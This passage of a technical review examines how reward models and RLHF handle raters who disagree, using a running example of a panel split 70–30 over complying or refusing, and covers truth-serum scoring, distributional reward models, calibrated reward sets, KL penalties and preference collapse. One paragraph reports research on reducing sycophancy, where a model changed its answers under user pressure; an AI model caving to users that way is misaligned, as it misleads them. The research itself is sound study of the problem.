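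The surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The art questions show how it can help an informed minority. Most works sell for less than $30,000, so people hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. An average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive.

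The method depends on the minority knowing something about the subject. Rutchick and colleagues used it to predict 216 American football games. Using all participants' answers, it got 111 right and majority vote got 116.5, with ties counting as half. Using only the answers of those who did best on a football quiz, it got 130 right and majority vote got 127.5. For US elections, it got 91 of 110 races right using people who did well on a politics quiz, and majority vote got 87.5. Using people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, it got only 79 races right and majority vote got 85. The method's leads are small enough to be luck, but the results suggest using it together with a knowledge test.

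*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses people's predictions of others' forecasts to find experts who have no track record. On 500 two-option problems, the method beat the alternatives it was tested against.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's earlier method, the Bayesian truth serum, gives each person a score. Someone who chooses answer $k$ receives

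$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this person's prediction for answer $j$. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second part accurate predictions. In the Reno example, everyone who answers "west" scores 0.90, and everyone who answers "east" scores −0.39.

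The "truth" in the name means honesty. In a large group whose members share the same background assumptions, people get their best expected score by reporting what they think, if others do too. This could be useful even for value judgments, since a developer wants those to be honest. But ten raters are too few for that guarantee, because each person's answer moves the observed share by ten percentage points.

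*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies the score to a language model instead of people. The model answered each true/false question several times, predicted the spread of its own answers, and was trained on the resulting scores. Under pressure from a user, the share of answers it changed fell from 23% to 4% and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, even though the training signal didn't include the correct answers. But every question had a correct answer, so this isn't evidence that the score can settle questions of value.

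### Where no fact exists

*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, proposes using Prelec's approach on almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. A developer could collect the answers and predictions, but the proof that the surprisingly popular answer is best assumes that one answer is correct and that people would vote differently if another answer were correct. Someone who believes in moral facts and thinks people's intuitions track them could accept this, but someone who regards the dispute as a clash of values would not think there is a correct answer to find.

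Its result for the example panel would depend on how well people know each other's opinions. If the panel's predictions match those in the Reno example, refusing is surprisingly popular and wins. If instead the seven expect 35% of people to prefer refusing and the three expect 40%, the average prediction is 36.5%. That is more than the actual 30%, so complying wins, even though everyone's own preferences are the same as before. The same minority view would therefore win if the panel underestimated how common it was and lose if the panel overestimated it.

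Weighting raters by their truth-serum scores would have the same problem. The dissenters would gain influence over refusals because the majority had underestimated how many of them there were, and that mistake has no bearing on whether the model should refuse.

### Heavy weights turn the panel into a lottery

Suppose that a developer weights the panel's votes by test scores anyway, and that the scores have nothing to do with opinions about refusals. If one rater gets all the weight, that person is a dissenter with probability 0.3. The dissenting view then becomes the whole pool. With probability 0.7, it vanishes. If two raters share the weight equally, both are dissenters in

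$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{10}{2}} = \frac{3}{45} = \frac{1}{15}$$

of cases. The table shows the chances for these and larger groups of equally weighted winners.

| Raters who share the weight | Refusing gets no weight | Even split | Refusing leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 7% |
| 3 | 29% | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The expected weight for refusing is 30% in every row, so the dissenters lose nothing on average. But the developer trains the model on only one outcome. A single winner decides all ten contested comparisons, so the reward model learns either that refusing is always better or that complying always is. Picking a new rater at random for each comparison would usually produce a mixture of labels close to the panel's own split.

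The dissenters do lose weight on average if the official answers to the test questions reflect the majority's norms. Suppose a quarter of the questions are really contested comparisons with "comply" as the official answer. Everyone gives 90% probability to the answer they favour, and on the other questions everyone favours the official answer. The dissenters' average Brier score is then 0.42, against 0.02 for the rest. Their share of the weight falls to 22% at $\tau = 1$ and to about 5% at $\tau = 5$. More questions of the same kind would make this result more certain.

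Test scores can also correlate with opinions when the questions are fair. People who know more about chemicals may be more cautious because they understand the danger. That is a good reason to give more weight to their risk estimates, but not to their votes.

### Limiting the weights

A developer who uses test scores can at least prevent one lucky rater from dominating the results. One possible rule keeps every weight between half and one and a half times an equal share, so each of the ten raters gets between 5% and 15%. The three dissenters together then get between 15% and 45%, so they always have some influence but can't outvote the other seven.

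The effective number of raters, calculated like the effective sample size for survey weights, measures how concentrated the weights are. For a panel of ten, it is 10 when the weights are equal and 1 when one rater gets all the weight. Under the 5–15% rule, it can't fall below 8. Developers should publish this number whenever they weight raters unequally.

The effective number doesn't detect biased test questions, however. At $\tau = 1$, the questions that reduced the dissenters' share from 30% to 22% leave an effective number of 9.7, which looks almost perfect. Developers should also report the share of weight on each side of the contested comparisons, before and after applying the test scores. If that share changed, they should check whether the test measured knowledge or agreement with the majority.

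## Reward models that predict a spread of judgments

A distributional reward model predicts how much people's rewards for an answer vary. A single reward for each answer can't represent both sides of a disagreement, so a developer who weights raters has to decide whose view wins before training starts. A distributional model lets the developer make that decision later, when choosing how the policy should handle the disagreement. Some of these models predict a mean and a variance for each answer, some predict a probability for each rating level, and others consist of a set of separate reward functions.

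### A mean and a variance for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the first two designs after showing what pooled comparisons leave out. They attribute disagreement to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. An answer's reward then varies with the hidden context. In the simplest version it follows a normal distribution, and the model has two outputs for each answer, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The chance that a rater prefers A is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than an independent draw from B's:

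$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which plays the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. Training again minimizes the negative log of the probability the model gives to the raters' choices. If every answer had the same fixed spread, the model would behave almost exactly like Bradley–Terry. Because the spread can vary, the model can fit a divided vote without shrinking the lead. With a lead of 3, the model predicts that almost all raters will prefer A if the combined spread (the square root in the formula) is 1, but only 70% will if it is 5.7.

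The spread should not shrink to zero as data accumulates, because it represents variation between judgments rather than a lack of training examples. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize it for a whole dataset with

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across answers}}{\text{variance of } \mu \text{ across answers} + \text{average } s^2},$$

which is 1 if the text of an answer fully determines its reward and falls as hidden context matters more.

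They tested this on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model wasn't given the instruction behind each comparison. When they trained the mean-variance model on only one kind of comparison, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When they combined the two, it fell to 0.53. The model therefore detected the conflict without labels for it, although a conflict between two opposing sets of instructions is easier to detect than disagreement among people who read the same instructions.

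### A probability for each rating level

A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't show that most people like an answer and the rest strongly dislike it. The categorical design can, because it divides the reward scale into levels and predicts a probability for each. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, the chance that answer A wins is the total probability of all combinations in which A's level is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This model's $r^2$ was 0.63 on the helpfulness data, 0.53 on the harmlessness data, and 0.41 on the two combined. The mean-variance model's $r^2$ was also lower on the combined data, but its values were much higher overall. So $r^2$ can be used to compare datasets under one design, but it isn't an absolute measure of disagreement.

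Zhang and colleagues trained a categorical model on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings. The model's target is the share of raters who gave each score, so it doesn't have to infer a spread from wins and losses.

A more recent version needs only comparisons. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, ask a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 9 and read off the probability it gives to each digit. Training raises the chance that the chosen answer's rating exceeds the rejected answer's:

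$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j)$$

The reward is the average rating. When Chen and colleagues replaced this loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across four benchmarks.

They also argue that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement between raters, but their main experiments measure accuracy and calibration, not disagreement. When each comparison has only one label, the loss is lowest when the chosen answer always gets a higher rating than the rejected one, so a wide spread isn't needed. Any spread that remains may reflect how hard the labels are to predict rather than how divided people are.

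### Detecting divided raters

Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether a predicted spread identifies comparisons on which raters disagree. They first changed the mean-variance model's training loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss uses only which answer won, while the new one uses every rater's label, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. A difference of less than 0.5 between the rewards counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model computes a probability for each label from its means and spreads, and training fits these probabilities to the share of raters who chose each label. During training, they also treat people's rewards for the two answers as correlated, more strongly when more raters called a tie, because people tend to judge similar answers alike.

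The researchers flag a pair as diverging when the spreads are large and one answer leads the other only slightly. For the categorical model, they multiply the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, so the product is high only if an answer is likely to get both ratings. For a Bradley–Terry model, they treat close scores as a sign of disagreement.

They measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random pair of answers on which raters disagree gets a higher disagreement score than a random pair on which they agree. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

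| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five rating levels | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

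Predicting a spread barely reduced accuracy, provided the model learned from the full labels. With the original loss, the mean-variance model was only slightly better than chance at predicting which answer a rater would prefer.

Ties probably explain why a small lead in the Bradley–Terry models is such a poor sign of disagreement. Pairs that most raters called a tie have the smallest leads, but they don't count as diverging because most raters agree that the two answers are equally good.

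An AUROC of 0.65 is modest. Suppose 24% of pairs diverge, as in HelpSteer2, and the disagreement scores of diverging and other pairs follow normal distributions of equal width. If a developer flagged the tenth of pairs with the highest scores, about 44% of the flagged pairs would diverge, and the developer would miss more than four fifths of all diverging pairs. That is accurate enough to choose which comparisons to send to more raters, but not to decide which ones are contested.

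Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself. If 70% of people prefer A, four random raters will all agree about a quarter of the time, and the comparison will then look uncontested. Even a model that predicted the true split exactly would get some of these comparisons wrong.

The model's highest divisiveness scores may be more trustworthy than its average ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the categorical model on answers to prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, models differed over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 more were open to several readings. They didn't read a random sample for comparison, but comply-or-refuse disputes made up only 4% of the diverging HelpSteer2 pairs they had coded.

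In research on offensive language, models have also predicted some disagreement from text but missed the most divided cases. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, used the text alone to predict the variance in raters' scores. Across three datasets, the rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45. They also measured polarization with an index that is 0 when all ratings are on one side of the scale and 1 when half the raters choose the low end and half the high end. For items close to 1, their models predicted only about 0.4. Such items were rare in training, and the models used a small, general-purpose text encoder, so a large language model might do better. But some causes of disagreement, such as raters' ideology or experience, aren't in the text.

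### One split, many possible spreads

A contested comparison gives a mean-variance model one number to learn from, the share of raters on each side, and the model has to explain it with a lead and two spreads. On the example panel, the 70–30 split fixes only the ratio

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}} = \Phi^{-1}(0.7) \approx 0.52.$$

A lead of 0.52 with a spread of 1 and a lead of 5.2 with a spread of 10 fit this split equally well. If leads are around 3 on comparisons where raters agree, the first pair means people hardly mind which answer the model gives, and the second means they hold strong and opposite views.

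The categorical model has the same problem. If refusing always gets a 5, complying could get a 9 from 70% of people and a 1 from the rest, or a 6 from 40% and a 5 from the rest. Counting ties as half a win, complying wins 70% of the time in both cases.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a general version of this for mean-variance models. Multiplying all means and spreads by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all the means, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A common multiplier would be harmless because it doesn't change which answers have the widest spread. But most datasets have only two answers per prompt, so only the model's tendency to treat similar texts alike links the scales of different comparisons.

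Their remedy is to collect information about single answers. Suppose each rater also reports whether an answer's reward is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ ("acceptable") and a high threshold $\tau_2$ ("good"). If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of raters say yes, the spread and mean follow directly:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and seven of the panel's ten raters call complying acceptable. If four of those seven also call it good, its spread is 1.3 and its mean is 0.7. If six do, only one rater calls it acceptable but not good, and the spread rises to 3.7 and the mean to 1.9. Training adds the loss on these anchor labels to the usual loss on comparisons.

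Zhang and colleagues get some of this information from the grades. If all ten raters call their preference significant, the fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 require a wide spread, while ten slight preferences fit a narrow one. Chen and colleagues have a similar remedy for the categorical model. They label answers as bad, normal or good, and train the model to put its probability on levels 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively.

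Fang and colleagues made their anchor labels from model scores instead of asking raters. They took scores from another reward model, Skywork, or from two DeepSeek language models, and divided each set into three bands. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, the anchored versions chose the better answer 78.4% to 82.1% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Plain mean-variance training scored 73.2%, and Bradley–Terry scored 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. Half of the anchor labels gave most of the gain.

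The gains were smaller on PPE-P, a test based on people's preferences. After training on the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, the anchored models scored 61.4% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels. After training on MultiPref, the version anchored with the smaller DeepSeek model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

These results don't show that anchors make the spread a better measure of disagreement. The anchored models learned from a strong judge's opinion of each answer, which the other models didn't have, and that alone could explain their higher accuracy. A single judge's score also contains no disagreement between people. If the model can't predict that score from the text, it will learn a wide spread even for an answer that everyone likes. The proof requires anchor labels from the same population as the comparisons, so a developer who wants to measure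 disagreement would have to get those labels from the raters too.

### A set of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with several complete reward functions instead of a spread around each answer. Each function $r_j$ ranks answers in its own way and has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights sum to 1. The share of the set that prefers A is

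$$\hat{p}(A \succ B) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,[\,r_j(A) > r_j(B)\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if this share equals the share of people who prefer A, for every pair of answers. To allow for error, Halpern and colleagues call a set $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the two shares is at most $\varepsilon$.

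Two reward functions are enough to bring the calibration error to zero on the example panel. One ranks complying higher and has a weight of 0.7, the other ranks refusing higher and has a weight of 0.3, and both match every rater on the other thirty comparisons. A single reward function that matches the majority has an error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on each contested comparison.

Real populations have more than two points of view, but a calibrated set can still be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. Random sampling shows why. Pick $k$ people and give each one's reward function an equal weight. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A, the share in the sample misses it by an average squared error of

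$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

At least one sample must do as well as the average, so 25 functions suffice for an error of 0.01. The theorem guarantees only that such a set exists. Even for a single prompt with known vote shares, no efficient algorithm finds a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme outliers from a well-calibrated set of functions without losing much calibration. An outlier is a function that disagrees with the population much more often than the best single function does. But a small, consistent minority can fit that description. If one rater in ten dissents on every contested comparison, that rater's reward function disagrees with the population nine times as often as the majority's does. In a perfectly calibrated set, a rule that removes functions whose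 ratio exceeds eight would delete the minority view, with little loss of calibration because the minority is small.

#### Training a set

Finding the best set of reward functions is too hard, so Halpern and colleagues build a set one function at a time. They fit the first function to soft labels. For each later function, they calculate the difference between the set's predicted share and the observed share on each comparison, train the new function on those errors, and recompute all the weights.

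On the panel, the first function would learn to favour complying. The error it left on the contested comparisons would push the second function towards refusing. But the first function would leave no error on the thirty agreed comparisons, so nothing would train the second to order those correctly. If the second got half of them wrong, minimising the error would give it a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.3, and the set would underrepresent the dissenters. Later functions could correct some of this.

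The researchers trained eight functions on each of four datasets, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and measured calibration on new prompts. They compared sets of functions with the best possible single function, which always ranks the majority's choice higher. Sets of two to four functions did better than the single function on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six functions.

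A single function is easy to beat on some of the data because its vote is all or nothing. Predicting an even split on every comparison would also beat it whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it was in MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The result on Reddit summaries is more informative because the average majority there was 84%. The comparison also leaves out the probabilities from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can match a 70–30 split exactly.

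A set has an advantage over those probabilities because each function gives a complete ranking and can train its own policy. To check that the functions differed, the researchers had each one rank 100 generated answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were distinct, though they differed least for the Reddit summaries.

#### Why the method needs no identities

Pairwise calibration depends only on the share of people who prefer each answer, so the developer doesn't need to know who cast which vote or sort raters into groups. The method therefore suits public datasets without rater identities, and the developer doesn't have to assume that people who share a trait think alike.

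However, many different populations produce the same shares. Suppose that people split evenly on every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Half may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. Or all six rankings may be equally common, so B is the favourite of a third of people. A calibrated set could match either population. Halpern and colleagues therefore don't claim to recover the real groups behind the votes, and they note that learning which of several answers people like best would require asking for rankings or favourites.

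### Opinions that cluster

The panel's raters fall into two camps with nobody in between. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a technique from image generators to design a reward model that can represent such camps without fixed rating levels. During training, the researchers add random noise to known ratings, and the model learns to use the prompt and answer to predict that noise. To score a new answer, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a reward is left. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible rewards, which can form one cluster or several.

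Wang and colleagues first looked for clusters in people's ratings. In HelpSteer2, 28% of answers had helpfulness ratings in separated clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, 37% of comparisons had separated clusters of overall preferences. They conclude that when raters disagree, their ratings often form clusters rather than varying slightly around an average.

With so few raters per item, though, gaps also appear by chance. Suppose opinion has a single peak, with 50% of people choosing the middle of a five-point scale, 20% choosing each level next to it, and 5% choosing each end. Three random raters will leave an empty level between their ratings 24% of the time. If such a gap counts as separated clusters, most of the 28% could come from populations with no camps.

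The more relevant test compares the model's rewards with people's ratings of the same answers. On one measure of distance between distributions, the diffusion model was 0.80 away from the helpfulness ratings, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that used the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness ratings, the diffusion model was better than the baseline on that measure but slightly worse on two others. The test didn't include a mean-variance or categorical model, so the advantage of allowing several clusters is unproven.

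The model's predicted rewards formed several clusters more often when raters disagreed more. This happened for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 56% of those with a gap of at least two points, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. But 38% is a high false-alarm rate. Only about a third of the answers with several clusters had received both low and high ratings, compared with a quarter of all answers.

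### Carelessness, conviction and who dissents

None of these designs distinguishes mistakes from firmly held views, because ten wavering raters can produce the same vote counts as the panel, and so the same best-fitting spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include both differences in values and irrational or noisy choices. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a two-to-one split in their hate speech data may mean only that one rater misread the post.

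Removing careless raters first would help, but there may be no obvious cutoff. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, raters' inconsistency scores varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

The same votes also fit a model in which raters have no real disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes, as Shejole and colleagues do, that each answer has one true reward and that raters differ in how reliably they follow it. Its model would attribute a split over refusals to differences in reliability, while a distributional model would attribute it to differences in what people want. The vote shares aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so a developer still needs the repeated items and written reasons that help diagnose a disagreement.

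A predicted spread describes how much judgments of an answer vary, without identifying who made them. It would be the same whether the same three people dissented on each of the panel's contested comparisons or three different people did each time. This matters for fairness and for some ways of using the reward. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that finding the single policy with the highest average reward across types of people can require knowing each rater's identity or type, which datasets often lack.

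The model has to learn the spread from its training ratings, and a few ratings per comparison give only a noisy estimate of it. With four raters per comparison and a true split of 70–30, the observed share has an average squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3 / 4 \approx 0.05$. With one rater, the error is 0.21 and every label looks unanimous. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds the same amount to every set's measured error, so training still favours the right set if there are enough comparisons. But a model trained on one vote per comparison can learn that people split 70–30 over a refusal only by recognizing that many different prompts raise the same dispute. Results on the WildBench prompts suggest that refusals may be among the easier disputes to recognize, but the model that picked them out was trained on several ratings per answer.

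## What a trained model does with disagreement in its reward

Even if a reward model records the panel's seven-to-three split exactly, a policy that only maximizes expected reward will comply every time. Developers usually also penalize the policy for departing from the starting model, and the size of that penalty determines how much of the split remains in the policy's responses.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

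Suppose the starting model complies with a contested request with probability $p_0$, and the trained policy complies with probability $p$. Training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $p = p_0$ and grows as the two probabilities move apart. The number $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At the best $p$, the slope of the whole expression is zero:

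$$r_A - r_B - \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right] = 0$$

Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}.$$

The policy's log-odds equal the old model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general version, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the old model times $e^{r/\beta}$.

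With soft labels, the panel's gap is 0.85. The table shows how often the policy then complies.

| Penalty strength | Starting model complies 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |

The policy reproduces the panel's 70% only when the penalty is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to comply or refuse. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy almost always complies, even if the starting model nearly always refused.

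A weak penalty also makes most of the work on pooling irrelevant to these requests. Agreement-based weights raise the gap from 0.85 to 1.11, but if the policy starts out equally likely to comply or refuse and the penalty is 0.1, it complies more than 99.9% of the time with or without them. For the compliance rate to stay between 30% and 70%, the weighted vote would have to fall between about 48% and 52%. Outside that range, changing the weights makes little difference unless it changes which side leads.

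Developers don't set the penalty's strength, $\beta$, to reflect how people's judgments are split. It is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for training that nearly erases minority preferences. The paper shows that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

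One account attributes mode collapse mostly to the starting model. If that model gives an answer zero probability, no finite reward can bring the answer back. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and describes the penalty as only opposing that goal. The formula allows for both causes, since the starting model supplies the first term and the reward supplies the second, which dominates when $\beta$ is small.

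To test their explanation, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers and compared the starting model's probabilities for the two texts. One text was usually far more probable than the other, possibly because the probability of a text falls quickly with its length. Comparing single texts probably exaggerates the problem for contested requests, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and the dissenters care about the total probability of a refusal, not the probability of one exact wording.

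Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, $-\ln \pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of giving answer $y$. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, regardless of the starting model. On the panel, it gives complying a probability of 70%.

The first version produced bad text, because almost all strings of words are meaningless and the bonus encourages the policy to try them. On the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to answers that were already reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. With this version, the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68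 on OPT-1.3B.

Those figures measure agreement with the reward model, not with people. A reward model that can't distinguish contested comparisons from others might assign complying a 92.5% probability in every comparison, as in the earlier calculation for the panel. A policy that matched it perfectly would comply 92.5% of the time.

Some narrowing of models' answers happens before any preference training. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models answer six World Values Survey questions as particular respondents from twelve countries, then divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the real respondents' answers. The ratio was 1.22 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.59 after another developer's Tulu 3 project trained it to follow instructions. Preference training with DPO then raised the ratio slightly, to 0.64.

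This tests the formula only indirectly, because the models were imitating other people and always gave their single most likely answer. It is still a reason not to treat the starting model as neutral. If instruction training has already removed most refusals, or most compliance, a strong KL penalty preserves that imbalance.

### What training costs people on average

Even a developer who cares only about the average user can't count on preference training to serve that user well. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio they call distortion:

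$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{average utility under the best possible policy}}{\text{average utility under the trained policy}}$$

A method's distortion is the highest value this ratio can take across all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses A over B with probability $\sigma(b(u_A - u_B))$. A large $b$ means people reliably choose what they like better, even if they like it only slightly better.

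Suppose the seven raters get 0.2 from complying and 0 from refusing, while the three get 0 from complying and 1 from refusing. Average utility is 0.14 if the model complies and 0.30 if it refuses. When $b = 1$, the seven choose almost at random because their preference is weak, and refusing wins 53% of comparisons. When $b = 10$, the seven usually choose complying despite their weak preference, and complying wins 62%. A policy that follows this majority and complies has a distortion of $0.30/0.14 \approx 2.1$.

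So hesitant choices reveal something about how much people care, and consistent ones hide it. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is 1.08 when $b = 1$, 2.5 when $b = 5$ and 5 when $b = 10$. The example panel's raters never waver, which corresponds to an unlimited $b$ and therefore no guarantee at all.

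Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy whose answers would not lose a vote to those of any other permitted policy. For large $b$, RLHF and DPO have at least about twice as much distortion when the policy can move freely from the starting model. When the policy must stay near that model, their distortion can grow exponentially with $b$, and it has no limit if the developer picks the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way.

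These are worst cases, calculated for a single prompt with unlimited data. Nash learning also does nothing for the three dissenters when there are only two answers. Raters prefer complying to refusing by seven to three, so complying beats any mixture of the two, and the policy moves as far towards complying as its constraint allows.

### Rules for acting on a spread of rewards

A developer with a distributional reward model, or a set of reward functions, still has to choose a rule for acting on the disagreement. The table applies five rules to two versions of the panel's dispute, with refusing counted as 0 for everyone.

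| Rule | Seven gain 1 from complying, three lose 5 | Seven gain 10, three lose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Refuse | Comply |
| Highest 10% quantile | Refuse | Refuse |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Refuse | Refuse |
| Draw a policy in proportion to support | Comply 70% of the time | Comply 70% of the time |
| Adapt to the user | Comply for the seven, refuse for the three | Comply for the seven, refuse for the three |

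Maximizing the mean across raters gives dissenters more influence the more they stand to lose. It requires knowing how much each side cares, which ordinary comparisons don't measure. And when the dissenters' total losses are smaller than the majority's gains, they lose every contested comparison and get nothing in return.

**Maximizing a low quantile** means judging each answer by how the people who like it least would rate it. With a 10% quantile, the dissenters can stop the model from complying because they are 30% of the panel, but a 5% minority couldn't, however badly the answer harmed them.

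This protection also depends on how the spread in scores is divided between the two answers, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose a mean-variance model fits the 70–30 split by putting complying 0.52 ahead of refusing, with a combined spread of 1. If the whole spread is assigned to complying, the 10% quantile is −0.76 for complying and 0 for refusing, so refusing wins. If the spread is divided equally, the quantiles are −0.39 and −0.91, so complying wins. Both divisions fit the same votes, so a developer using this rule needs separate ratings of single answers.

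**Protecting the worst-off group** is the aim of *MaxMin-RLHF*, in which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first sort people into groups by their preferences and fit a reward function to each group. They then train the policy to maximize the lowest expected reward that any group gets:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r_u(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward function and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. They also prove that training on a single reward leaves each group with a shortfall. The lower bound on this shortfall is larger for small groups with distinctive preferences and grows as the KL penalty weakens.

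They trained a model on film reviews, where a majority of raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. Training on a single reward produced very positive reviews and ignored length. But a review can be both short and positive, so a better method could satisfy both groups. The panel's dispute is harder because any answer that pleases one side displeases the other.

The main problem with the worst-off rule is that a minority can prevail even when it has little to lose. In the second version of the dispute, complying would give seven people 10 each and take 1 from each of the other three. The net gain is 67, but the rule still selects refusal. *MPO* (2025), a later method that mixes separately trained policies, shows that the worst-off rule is a weighted average whose weights move to whichever group does worst. Under fixed weights, the dissenters would need more than 10/11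 (about 91%) of the total weight to prevail, although they are 30% of the panel.

A defender could answer that some losses, such as serious injury, shouldn't be traded against convenience for others. That supports protecting people from particular harms, but not letting every group veto anything it mildly dislikes.

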